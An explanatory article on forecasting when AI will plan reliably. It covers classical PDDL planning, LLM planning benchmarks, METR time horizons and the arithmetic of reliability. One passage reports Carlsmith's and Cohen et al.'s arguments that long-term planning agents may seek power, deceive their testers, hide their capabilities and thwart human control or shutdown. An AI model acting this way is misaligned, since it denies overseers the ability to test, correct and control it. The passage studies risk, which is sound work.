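# Forecasting when AI will plan reliably, and why experts disagree about the date

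## What planning means for an AI system, and how the question arose

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions towards a goal by working out what each action would lead to. People do it when they arrange a trip or pick university courses, and computer programs have done it within narrow limits for more than fifty years. Experts disagree about whether and how reliably the AI systems of the 2020s plan, and about when AI will do so reliably. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what "planning" means, since the word covers anything from routing one delivery to running a project for months. This section starts with the narrowest sense because it has an exact definition.

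### A package from Paris to London

A planning task has an initial state, a set of available actions and a goal. In an example adapted from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the goal is for the package to be in London. The initial state is the list of facts that hold at the start, namely where the truck and the package are and that a road joins the two cities. The available actions are loading, driving and unloading. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Loading, for instance, requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, in this case loading the package, driving to London and unloading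 it.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) writes such a task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function γ gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if the preconditions of a are not met. A plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if every action is applicable in the state where it is taken, with s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t), and the final state s_T is in G. A plan can therefore fail because one of its actions is not applicable or because it ends without reaching the goal. "Drive, load, unload" fails at the second step, since the truck is then in London and the package is not. In "Load, drive", both actions are applicable, but the plan misses the goal because the package is still in the truck.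 A simple program can catch both errors, which is why researchers like these tasks as tests.

A classical planner is a program that searches for a valid plan in a formally described task. The usual language for the description is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It dates from 1998 and, as *Answer Set Planning* (2022) recounts, evolved from STRIPS, a language that the Stanford Research Institute introduced in 1971. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file holds what all deliveries share:

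```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types truck package city)
  (:predicates
    (truck-at ?t - truck ?c - city)
    (package-at ?p - package ?c - city)
    (in ?p - package ?t - truck)
    (road ?from - city ?to - city))
  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (package-at ?p ?c) (truck-at ?t ?c))
    :effect (and (not (package-at ?p ?c)) (in ?p ?t)))
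  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?from - city ?to - city)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (not (truck-at ?t ?from)) (truck-at ?t ?to)))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (in ?p ?t) (truck-at ?t ?c))
    :effect (and (not (in ?p ?t)) (package-at ?p ?c))))
```

The task file holds this particular delivery:

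```
(define (problem paris-to-london)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects truck1 - truck
            parcel - package
            paris london - city)
  (:init (truck-at truck1 paris) (package-at parcel paris)
         (road paris london) (road london paris))
  (:goal (package-at parcel london)))
```

Words with a question mark are slots that the planner fills with objects, and "not" in an effect deletes a fact. The names carry no meaning for the program, so replacing "drive" with a random string throughout would not change the search.

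The search is simple here because the task has only six possible states: two places for the truck times three for the package (Paris, London, or in the truck). Planning becomes hard as tasks grow. With ten cities, ten packages and one truck that can hold them all, there are 10 × 11¹⁰ states, or about 259 billion. The number of possible decision sequences grows just as fast. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that N decisions with K options each make K^N sequences, far too many to evaluate one by one.

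Most planners guide their search with a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the simplest version, greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Fast Downward, the planner presented in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011), also searches forward from the initial state. *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* (2024) explains that one heuristic available in Fast Downward ignores whatever actions undo, so a truck that drives from Paris to London is treated as being in both cities.

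In the delivery example, two actions are possible at the start. Loading the package leads to a state estimated to need two more actions (drive, unload). Driving off empty leads to a state estimated to need three (drive back, load, unload). The second estimate is too low, because the real truck would have to drive to London again, for a total of four actions. The estimates still rank the two states correctly, so the planner continues from the state with the loaded truck, adds driving and unloading to the plan, and stops. A bad heuristic slows the search, but any plan the search finds is valid because it only applies actions whose preconditions hold.

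This guarantee depends on classical planning's assumptions that there is only one agent, that it can observe its world completely, and that the outcomes of its actions are certain. Somebody also has to write the domain file.

### Why a chess champion could not plan a week

Game programs look ahead in a similar way, with an opponent choosing every second move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through sequences of moves and replies and scored the position at the end of each. Go has too many possible moves for this approach. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and combined them with Monte Carlo tree search. Kuperwajs and colleagues define this as a method that averages the results of many simulated continuations and divides its effort between promising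 lines and unexplored ones.

Neither program could have planned a person's week. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that this kind of search relied on the rules of the game or an accurate simulator, which kept it out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. In chess, the legal moves form a short list, each has one known result, and checkmate is beyond dispute. A step in a weekly plan, such as asking Anna to move Thursday's meeting, is less predictable because she may agree, refuse or not answer. Nobody can list all the alternatives to that step, new work turns up on Wednesday, and whether the week went well is partly a matter of opinion.

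Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero, which went further. It learned its own world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings change when it acts, and used that model to search. It matched AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games. But extra search helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per decision. The team suggests this may be because the learned model was less accurate in the Atari games. Planning helps less when the model is inaccurate. MuZero's model also took enormous practice to learn, and even the version designed to need less data used 200 million frames of play per game. That much practice is possible in a game because programmers can restart it as often as they like, which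 they can't do with a working week.

### What language models changed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and it has the breadth that Deep Blue lacked. It will write a plan for the week on request, without a domain file, and the plan will usually allow for colleagues who don't answer. The doubts are about how it produces the plan.

An LLM writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The basic procedure cannot take a token back. If the LLM writes "drive to London" before loading the package, the truck has left without it. A classical planner would have compared both openings and discarded the worse one. The network also uses no more computation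 on a token that decides the whole plan than on a comma. Many researchers concluded that an LLM could only imitate plans in its training text. In their paper on frontier models, Corrêa and colleagues summarise the argument that LLMs are "sophisticated pattern matchers", fluent but unable to reason through problems with many steps.

Producing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning, because it doesn't determine what the network computes before each token. People also speak one word at a time, often with the end of the sentence in mind. To predict the first step of a valid plan well, a network might have to work out something about the later steps.

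The text can also serve as scratch paper. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success), to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model can write down the state after each action, find that a precondition fails and start again before it commits to a plan, much as a classical planner backtracks. Corrêa and colleagues could read some of this intermediate text for Google's Gemini models. On puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, a model often took every stack down to the table and built the goal from there, which is safe but takes extra moves. It is uncertain how faithfully such text records the underlying computation, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ignore it and check only the actions.

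An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools or in an environment. Developers usually build one by running an LLM in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, such as a database query or a message, the program adds the result to the text, and the model chooses the next action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use the word only for systems whose next action depends on a history of interactions with their environment. A system that reasons at length and then gives a finished answer does not qualify, even if its developers call it an agent. They also distinguish actions that inspect the world from actions that change it. A delivery agent can check whether the package is in Paris before the truck leaves, and revise the plan if it is not.

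An agent can discover some of the rules as it works, which eases the problem that kept Deep Blue from planning office work. But it also risks taking actions it can't undo, such as sending a customer the wrong message. Chess programs didn't face this risk while searching, because they could discard bad moves before playing them.

### From Geist's question to the reasoning models

The question of when machines would plan well is older than language models. In an article based on a 2005 conference talk, the computer scientist Dana Nau judged that automated planning was mature enough for uses from game playing to the control of space vehicles. Edward Geist (2017), in *(Automated) planning for tomorrow*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, granted that the theory had advanced a long way but asked whether practical performance would follow. He wrote that if applications went on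 stagnating, planning could hold back all of AI even as other subfields matured. Modest progress would bring modest economic and military uses. If planning had a breakthrough like that of reinforcement learning, which by then had users from robotics to finance, AI might fully realise both its promise and its dangers.

Nau and Geist can both be right, because a planner may help control a spacecraft that engineers have fully described to it and still be useless where nobody has written such a description.

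Geist's three outcomes were about the subfield of automated planning. The next impetus came from language models, which were developed outside that subfield. Early studies, conducted between 2022 and 2024, concluded that LLMs could not plan. The best known used PlanBench, a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the LLM-written plans in these studies often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. Disguising names makes no difference to a classical planner, so the failures suggested that the models relied more on familiar words than on the rules. Later studies found that prompting a model to reason step by step helped only when the prompt closely fitted the problem. They also found that plans got worse when an LLM criticised its own work but improved when a sound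 external checker did so.

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a position paper that LLMs cannot plan but can help by proposing plans for a checker to accept or reject. The same year, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote a magazine article on the question for general readers.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. Other developers soon followed, and planning scores rose steeply. Corrêa and colleagues now regard the question of whether LLMs can plan as "settling", with the best models matching specialised planners on competition tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who also had models act step by step, still want proof from validated actions before anyone credits agents with planning.

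### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when something will arrive. Probabilities over dates are better than a single year, which doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives some capability a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years, 50% within 8 and 90% within 30. The median is then 8 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2 and 30 years. The remaining 10% covers the chance that the capability arrives after 30 years or never.

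The range in this example runs from 6 years below the median to 22 years above it. Technology forecasts are often lopsided like this because the earliest possible date is today, while delays can last decades. The median of year 8 means that the event has a 50% chance of happening by then, not that it is predicted for that year. The median also moves later as time passes without the event, even if there is no other news. If the event doesn't happen in the first 2 years, which had a 10% chance, the chance that it happens by year 8 falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%.

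Some surveys ask for a median on the condition that the event happens, which yields an earlier date than asking without that condition. If a forecaster puts 20% on "never" and gives a conditional median of 20 years, the overall probability of arrival within 20 years is half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. For a group, the median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Three people who answer 3, 8 and 40 years have the same median as three who answer 7, 8 and 9.

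This arithmetic is little help when two forecasters are predicting different events. A forecaster can give a date for planning-capable AI, meaning an AI system that plans reliably, only after stating the kind of planning and the success rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A system that gets the package to London six times in ten may be developed years before one that does so 99 times in 100, and a haulage firm would care only about the second.

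## Deciding what would count as arrival

Forecasters who ask when AI will plan reliably could mean at least four different events. Two of them, matching the classical planners and finishing long tasks, can be judged by results alone. The other two, planning with a learned world model and planning with an understanding of one's own situation, also depend on how a system works inside, which is harder to check.

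### Matching the classical planners

The easiest event to settle is an AI system solving formally described tasks as often as classical planners do. Corrêa and colleagues tested this on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, each with its own rules, as in the delivery example. A task counted as solved if the system found any valid plan, however long. The LLMs received the PDDL files and could use no tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks. By that standard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passes with 245 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fails with 20.

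By this definition, AI that can plan already exists, but it passed by only 11 tasks, and small changes to the definition reverse the result. When random strings replaced the names of actions and objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, three fewer than the planner Scorpion Maidu. Gemini would also fail if it had to match the planner in every domain, since it solved 16 of the 45 tasks in the Rovers domain and the planner solved 31. If only the shortest possible plan counted, classical planners would still be well ahead, according to Corrêa and colleagues. The winning score is a success rate of 68%, which is good for a competition with very hard tasks but too low for a haulage firm to rely on.

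### Finishing long tasks

Most work is not specified in a formal planning language such as PDDL. The research organisation METR gives AI agents software and research tasks for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person takes. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters can then predict when an agent will first reach a horizon of, say, 30 minutes at 80%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%, so it meets a 30-minute threshold only at the lower success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Later models have much longer horizons.

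An agent can miss such a target without planning badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. An agent that books flights might sensibly decide to compare times, baggage rules and prices, and then misread a price. The distinction matters to somebody asking whether machines can plan, though a company that buys finished work has no reason to care which of the two went wrong.

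Task length is also ambiguous. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, count the decisions or actions a task requires, and an hour of human work might contain ten of them or a thousand. The type of task matters too. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that a program could score every task in METR's suite and that none involved dealing with other agents. A long horizon on such tasks does not show that an agent could get Anna to move Thursday's meeting.

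### Planning in an unfamiliar world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, set a different test. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) reports that at a London event he named planning, reasoning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world as four abilities that people and animals have and current AI lacks. He wanted machines to learn a world model from sensors and video, so that they could predict, for instance, where a chair will end up if it is pushed to the left. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that use such models to plan actions "possibly hierarchically".

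Hierarchical planning means planning at several levels of detail. Someone moving house decides to hire a van for Saturday, later decides which room to pack first, and works out how to wrap a cup only when holding it. Nobody could plan the whole move as individual hand movements, because at ten movements a second, an eight-hour day has 288,000 of them.

People pass this test, but LeCun thinks LLMs fail it because they learn from text and understand the physical world only superficially. MuZero needed hundreds of millions of frames of practice per game to learn its world model, so it would fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. V-JEPA 2, a June 2025 model that follows LeCun's approach, comes closer. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan for robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its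 training data, and the arms picked up and placed objects to match a picture of the goal. This is planning with a learned world model in a new place, but picking up and placing an object is a short task at one level of detail.

A forecaster who adopts this definition has to decide whether to count a machine that succeeds without the mechanism it describes. If a household robot that ran on an LLM did all the chores in an unfamiliar house, some would conclude that the LLM had a world model and others that chores don't require one. LeCun's "possibly" also leaves open whether several levels of detail are necessary. A safer definition would specify the house, the chores and what practice the robot is allowed beforehand, and leave out the mechanism.

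### Planning with an understanding of one's own situation

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined planning for another purpose, to identify AI systems that might seek power over people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) attributes "agentic planning" to a system that has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and acts on the resulting plans. The system need not use a particular algorithm, as long as this description fits closely enough to predict what it does. MuZero and AlphaGo meet the definition, but a thermostat does not. Nor does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request, unless it does so to promote its own objectives. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans are not in themselves evidence of agentic planning.

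"Strategic awareness" is a stricter criterion because the system's models must represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, the system could say about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models when it planned. A person meets this criterion, but AlphaGo doesn't because it models only the game of Go. An LLM agent may answer both questions fluently, but a tester would still have to show that it uses the answers when it plans.

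Carlsmith does not require the system's objectives to be long-term. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus on "long-term planning agents" in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They argue that these agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to uncover this. They would forbid developers to build such agents. If governments agreed, the law could delay the agents' arrival even after the technology made them possible. Their arrival would also be hard to date, because a system that deceives its testers about its aims might also hide how well it plans.

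### What reliability costs

Whichever event a forecaster picks, a high success rate is hard to reach, because a long plan offers many chances to fail. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability p², and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length an agent can reach at success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), or

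n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right can therefore complete only a one-step job with 99% reliability. The formula can also be used to find the accuracy needed for a longer job. To finish a 100-step job half the time, an agent can make no more than one error in about 145 steps on average, and to finish it 99% of the time, no more than one in about 10,000.

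Pessimists and optimists use the same arithmetic but disagree about whether per-step accuracy will keep rising. LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps but makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Ord replaced steps with minutes of human working time. In his model, an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute, so its chance of success halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, called the agent's half-life. An agent with half-life h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so h is its 50% horizon. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the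 99% horizon about a seventieth.

He also converted these fractions into waiting times. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon about two years after, and the 99% horizon about four. If horizons doubled every four months instead, the wait for 99% would be about two years.

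### When one mistake affects the next

In both formulas, every mistake is fatal and the risk of making one is constant. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, provided they detect them and can undo them. Suppose an agent with p = 0.99 detects and repairs nine errors in ten. Then only one step in 1,000 does lasting harm, and the agent's 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that an early GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had failed, while newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake. The newer agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback.

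One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave LLMs a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model only had to carry it out. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, almost never got the first step wrong, but within 15 turns more than half of its attempts contained an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

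To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Very large models were mostly unaffected by length, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. This may be because an LLM learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

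Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history with no errors. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models aim for success at the task, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the text helped. They also tested how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, the formula would imply that it made one error in roughly 9,750 steps and could manage only 98 steps at 99% accuracy. Adding up numbers is far simpler than office work, so these step counts don't apply to office tasks. But the experiments show that p can fall during a task, and that some ways of training and running a model prevent this.

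METR's more varied tasks at first seemed to show the opposite, with an agent's risk of failure falling as it gets further into a task. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord replaced his constant failure rate with a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on tasks of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k) and λ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. The best-fitting k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

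For a given 50% horizon, a falling risk of failure means that more of the failures come early, which lowers the success rate on short tasks. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes at a constant risk, but only about half a minute on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

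Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that none of these curves can show a falling risk within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The average success rate is then 75% on 10-minute tasks, 62% on 20-minute tasks and 55% on 30-minute tasks. Someone who read these figures as the course of a single task would wrongly infer that the risk of failure fell from 25% in the first ten minutes to 17% in the next ten and 11% in the ten after that.

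Repeated runs can help distinguish the explanations. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises as the task goes on, the two short successes are more likely. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model for which the risk clearly fell. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the risk seemed to rise. In a newer release, that result disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

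The analysis is a preprint by one author that rests on assumptions the data can't verify, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. A rising risk could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out, someone would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Until then, forecasters should distrust any conversion of a 50% horizon into a 99% one.

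### A question that somebody could settle

A usable question fixes the type of task, the length, the success rate, the permitted tools, the cost and the judge. For example:

> Before 1 January 2030, will an AI agent complete, on its first attempt, at least 80% of 400 unpublished software projects that each take an experienced engineer eight hours? The agent receives the goal but no list of steps. It may use a code editor, a terminal and the web, but no human help. It must cost less per project than the engineer's pay for eight hours. An independent laboratory runs the trial and counts a project as complete if it passes tests the laboratory wrote beforehand.

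Suppose, for illustration, that the best agent at the time has a half-life of 30 hours on such projects and a constant risk of failure. It costs $200 per project, and the engineer would earn $600. Its expected success rate is 2^(−8/30), or 83%, so the answer is probably yes. Each row of the table changes only one clause.

| Clause changed | Agent's result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83%, at $200 | Yes |
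| Type: projects that depend on colleagues' replies, assumed to cut the half-life to 15 hours | 69% | No |
| Length: 16 hours | 69% | No |
| Success rate: at least 90% | 83% | No |
| Tools: no web access, assumed to cut the half-life to 20 hours | 76% | No |
| Cost: at most a quarter of the engineer's pay | $200, limit $150 | No |
| Judge: an engineer, assumed to reject a tenth of the projects that pass the tests | 75% | No |

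The number of projects matters because luck can decide a small trial. With 400 projects, this agent has a less than 5% chance of falling short of 80% by bad luck, but with 40 the chance is nearly one in four. Higher success rates take larger trials to confirm. An agent would have to complete 299 projects in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that its true success rate was above 99%. METR's researchers said in 2025 that they had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate.

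The criterion includes "at the first attempt" because a second try can change the result. With three tries at each 16-hour project, the agent's success rate would rise from 69% to 97% if the tries were independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, since an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again.

Forecasters are most likely to forget the clause on tools. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model from its harness, the software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools, memory and ways to recover from errors. They report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. In the competition against classical planners, a clause permitting tools could have made the result meaningless, because any LLM able to start the planner Scorpion Maidu could have matched its 234 solved tasks.

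Chen and colleagues warn that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data. Testing on unpublished projects avoids the leaks. Weak tests are harder to rule out. A human reviewer would catch some bad work that they miss, but would judge more slowly and less consistently.

Whether the definition of arrival should include cost depends on what the forecast is for. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an agent that is reliable enough to plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that more computing power alone can make agents reliable, said such an agent would convince him, because he did not expect cost to be a barrier for long. An employer deciding whom to hire next year still needs a definition that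 includes cost.

Narayanan also complains that questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be very narrow, and would rather test whole worldviews against many indicators. A forecaster can partly do this by asking the same question at several success rates. Under the half-life model, an agent needs a half-life of about 25 hours to complete 80% of the eight-hour projects, 53 hours to complete 90%, and 552 hours to complete 99%.

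## Testing how well current systems plan

Researchers have tested language models on planning since 2022, and the results have gone from almost complete failure to a narrow win over the best classical planners. The models improved a great deal, but the tests also differed, and some could not tell planning apart from recall, or a bad plan from a failure to write out a long answer.

### How to build a sound test

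A tester should start by generating new tasks, because an LLM may have seen published tasks and their solutions during training. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine LLMs 93 tasks from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each solved 63.4%. Goebel and Zips could not tell how much of this was reasoning and how much was recall. They suspected that the training data had covered the elevator domain, because even models without reasoning training did well on its tasks. New tasks prevent a model from recalling their solutions, but it may still recall a general method, such as one for stacking blocks.

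A program should then check every plan, action by action, because the tester may otherwise accept a plan that merely reads well. In the same study, Llama 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, produced plans in which only 13.9% of the actions were executable. Even for o1, the figure was 73.4%.

A test also needs to compare the LLM with a strong classical planner. In the competition that Corrêa and colleagues ran, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA, the planner that earlier studies of LLMs commonly used for comparison, solved 204. A tester who compared GPT-5 only with LAMA would have concluded that it had caught up with classical planners, but another classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 29 more tasks than GPT-5.

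Finally, the tester should replace every name with a random string and run the test again. The "drive" action from the delivery example might then look like this:

```
(:action qvx7
  :parameters (?a - k3w ?b - m9t ?c - m9t)
  :precondition (and (zr4 ?a ?b) (hj8 ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (not (zr4 ?a ?b)) (zr4 ?a ?c)))
```

Replacing the familiar words in a planning problem with unfamiliar ones makes no difference to a classical planner, but an LLM loses whatever help it got from knowing about trucks and roads. Without this version of the test, a tester can't tell whether the model used the problem's rules or guessed what usually comes next from the familiar words.

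### PlanBench and the first reasoning model

The standard PlanBench set has 600 tasks about stacking three to five blocks, with plans of 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that GPT-4 solved 210 of them, or 35%. When they disguised the names in the tasks, it solved one. They then told GPT-4 what each disguised name stood for, so that it could translate the task back, but its score rose only to 10%. LLMs are good at translation, so this suggests that GPT-4 could not combine two things it could do separately. The best LLM without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks, and no such model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that LLMs retrieve approximate answers from their training data.

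OpenAI's o1-preview did far better. The table combines that paper's results with those of a follow-up published a month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which added problems about delivering packages.

| Tasks | Number | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking, ordinary names | 600 | 97.8% |
| Block-stacking, disguised names | 600 | 52.8% |
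| Block-stacking, random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Block-stacking, 6 to 20 blocks, ordinary names | 110 | 23.6% |
| Package delivery, ordinary names | 200 | 94% |
| Package delivery, random strings | 200 | 52% |

The larger block-stacking tasks needed 20 to 40 steps, and most of the successes were on tasks that needed fewer than 28. A constant error rate per step cannot explain such a steep fall in the success rate. Every task in the original set took at least two steps, so a success rate of 97.8% implies an accuracy of at least 98.9% per step. At that accuracy, even a 40-step plan would succeed 64% of the time. Either the steps must have become harder as the number of blocks grew, or the model must have reached a limit on how much it could reason. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the amount of hidden reasoning levelled off on longer tasks, and suspected that OpenAI had capped it in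 this early version.

The researchers also altered 100 tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. When the tasks used ordinary names, o1-preview correctly called 27 of them impossible, gave an empty answer to 19 and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the names, it recognised only 16 as impossible and, in a separate check, wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible. A score based only on solvable tasks doesn't measure whether a system can recognise impossible ones, but a haulage firm would want to know that a delivery was impossible before the truck left.

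The improvement was also expensive, with a hundred tasks costing $42.12 on o1-preview compared with $1.80 on GPT-4. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

### Apple's puzzles

Nine months after the first o1-preview results, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had a more basic limit. They gave several of these models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. The number of moves, T(n), is therefore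 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1.

On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds solved almost nothing. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255 moves to solve. Giving them the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, made no difference.

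Apple's paper drew objections within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is present. According to a second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. The Apple team used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs. At most five pairs can cross in that boat, but the team also tested six or more and counted every attempt as a failure.

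This was a bad mistake, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, but almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. If so, its success depended more on familiarity with the puzzle than on the number of moves, as GPT-4's had on PlanBench.

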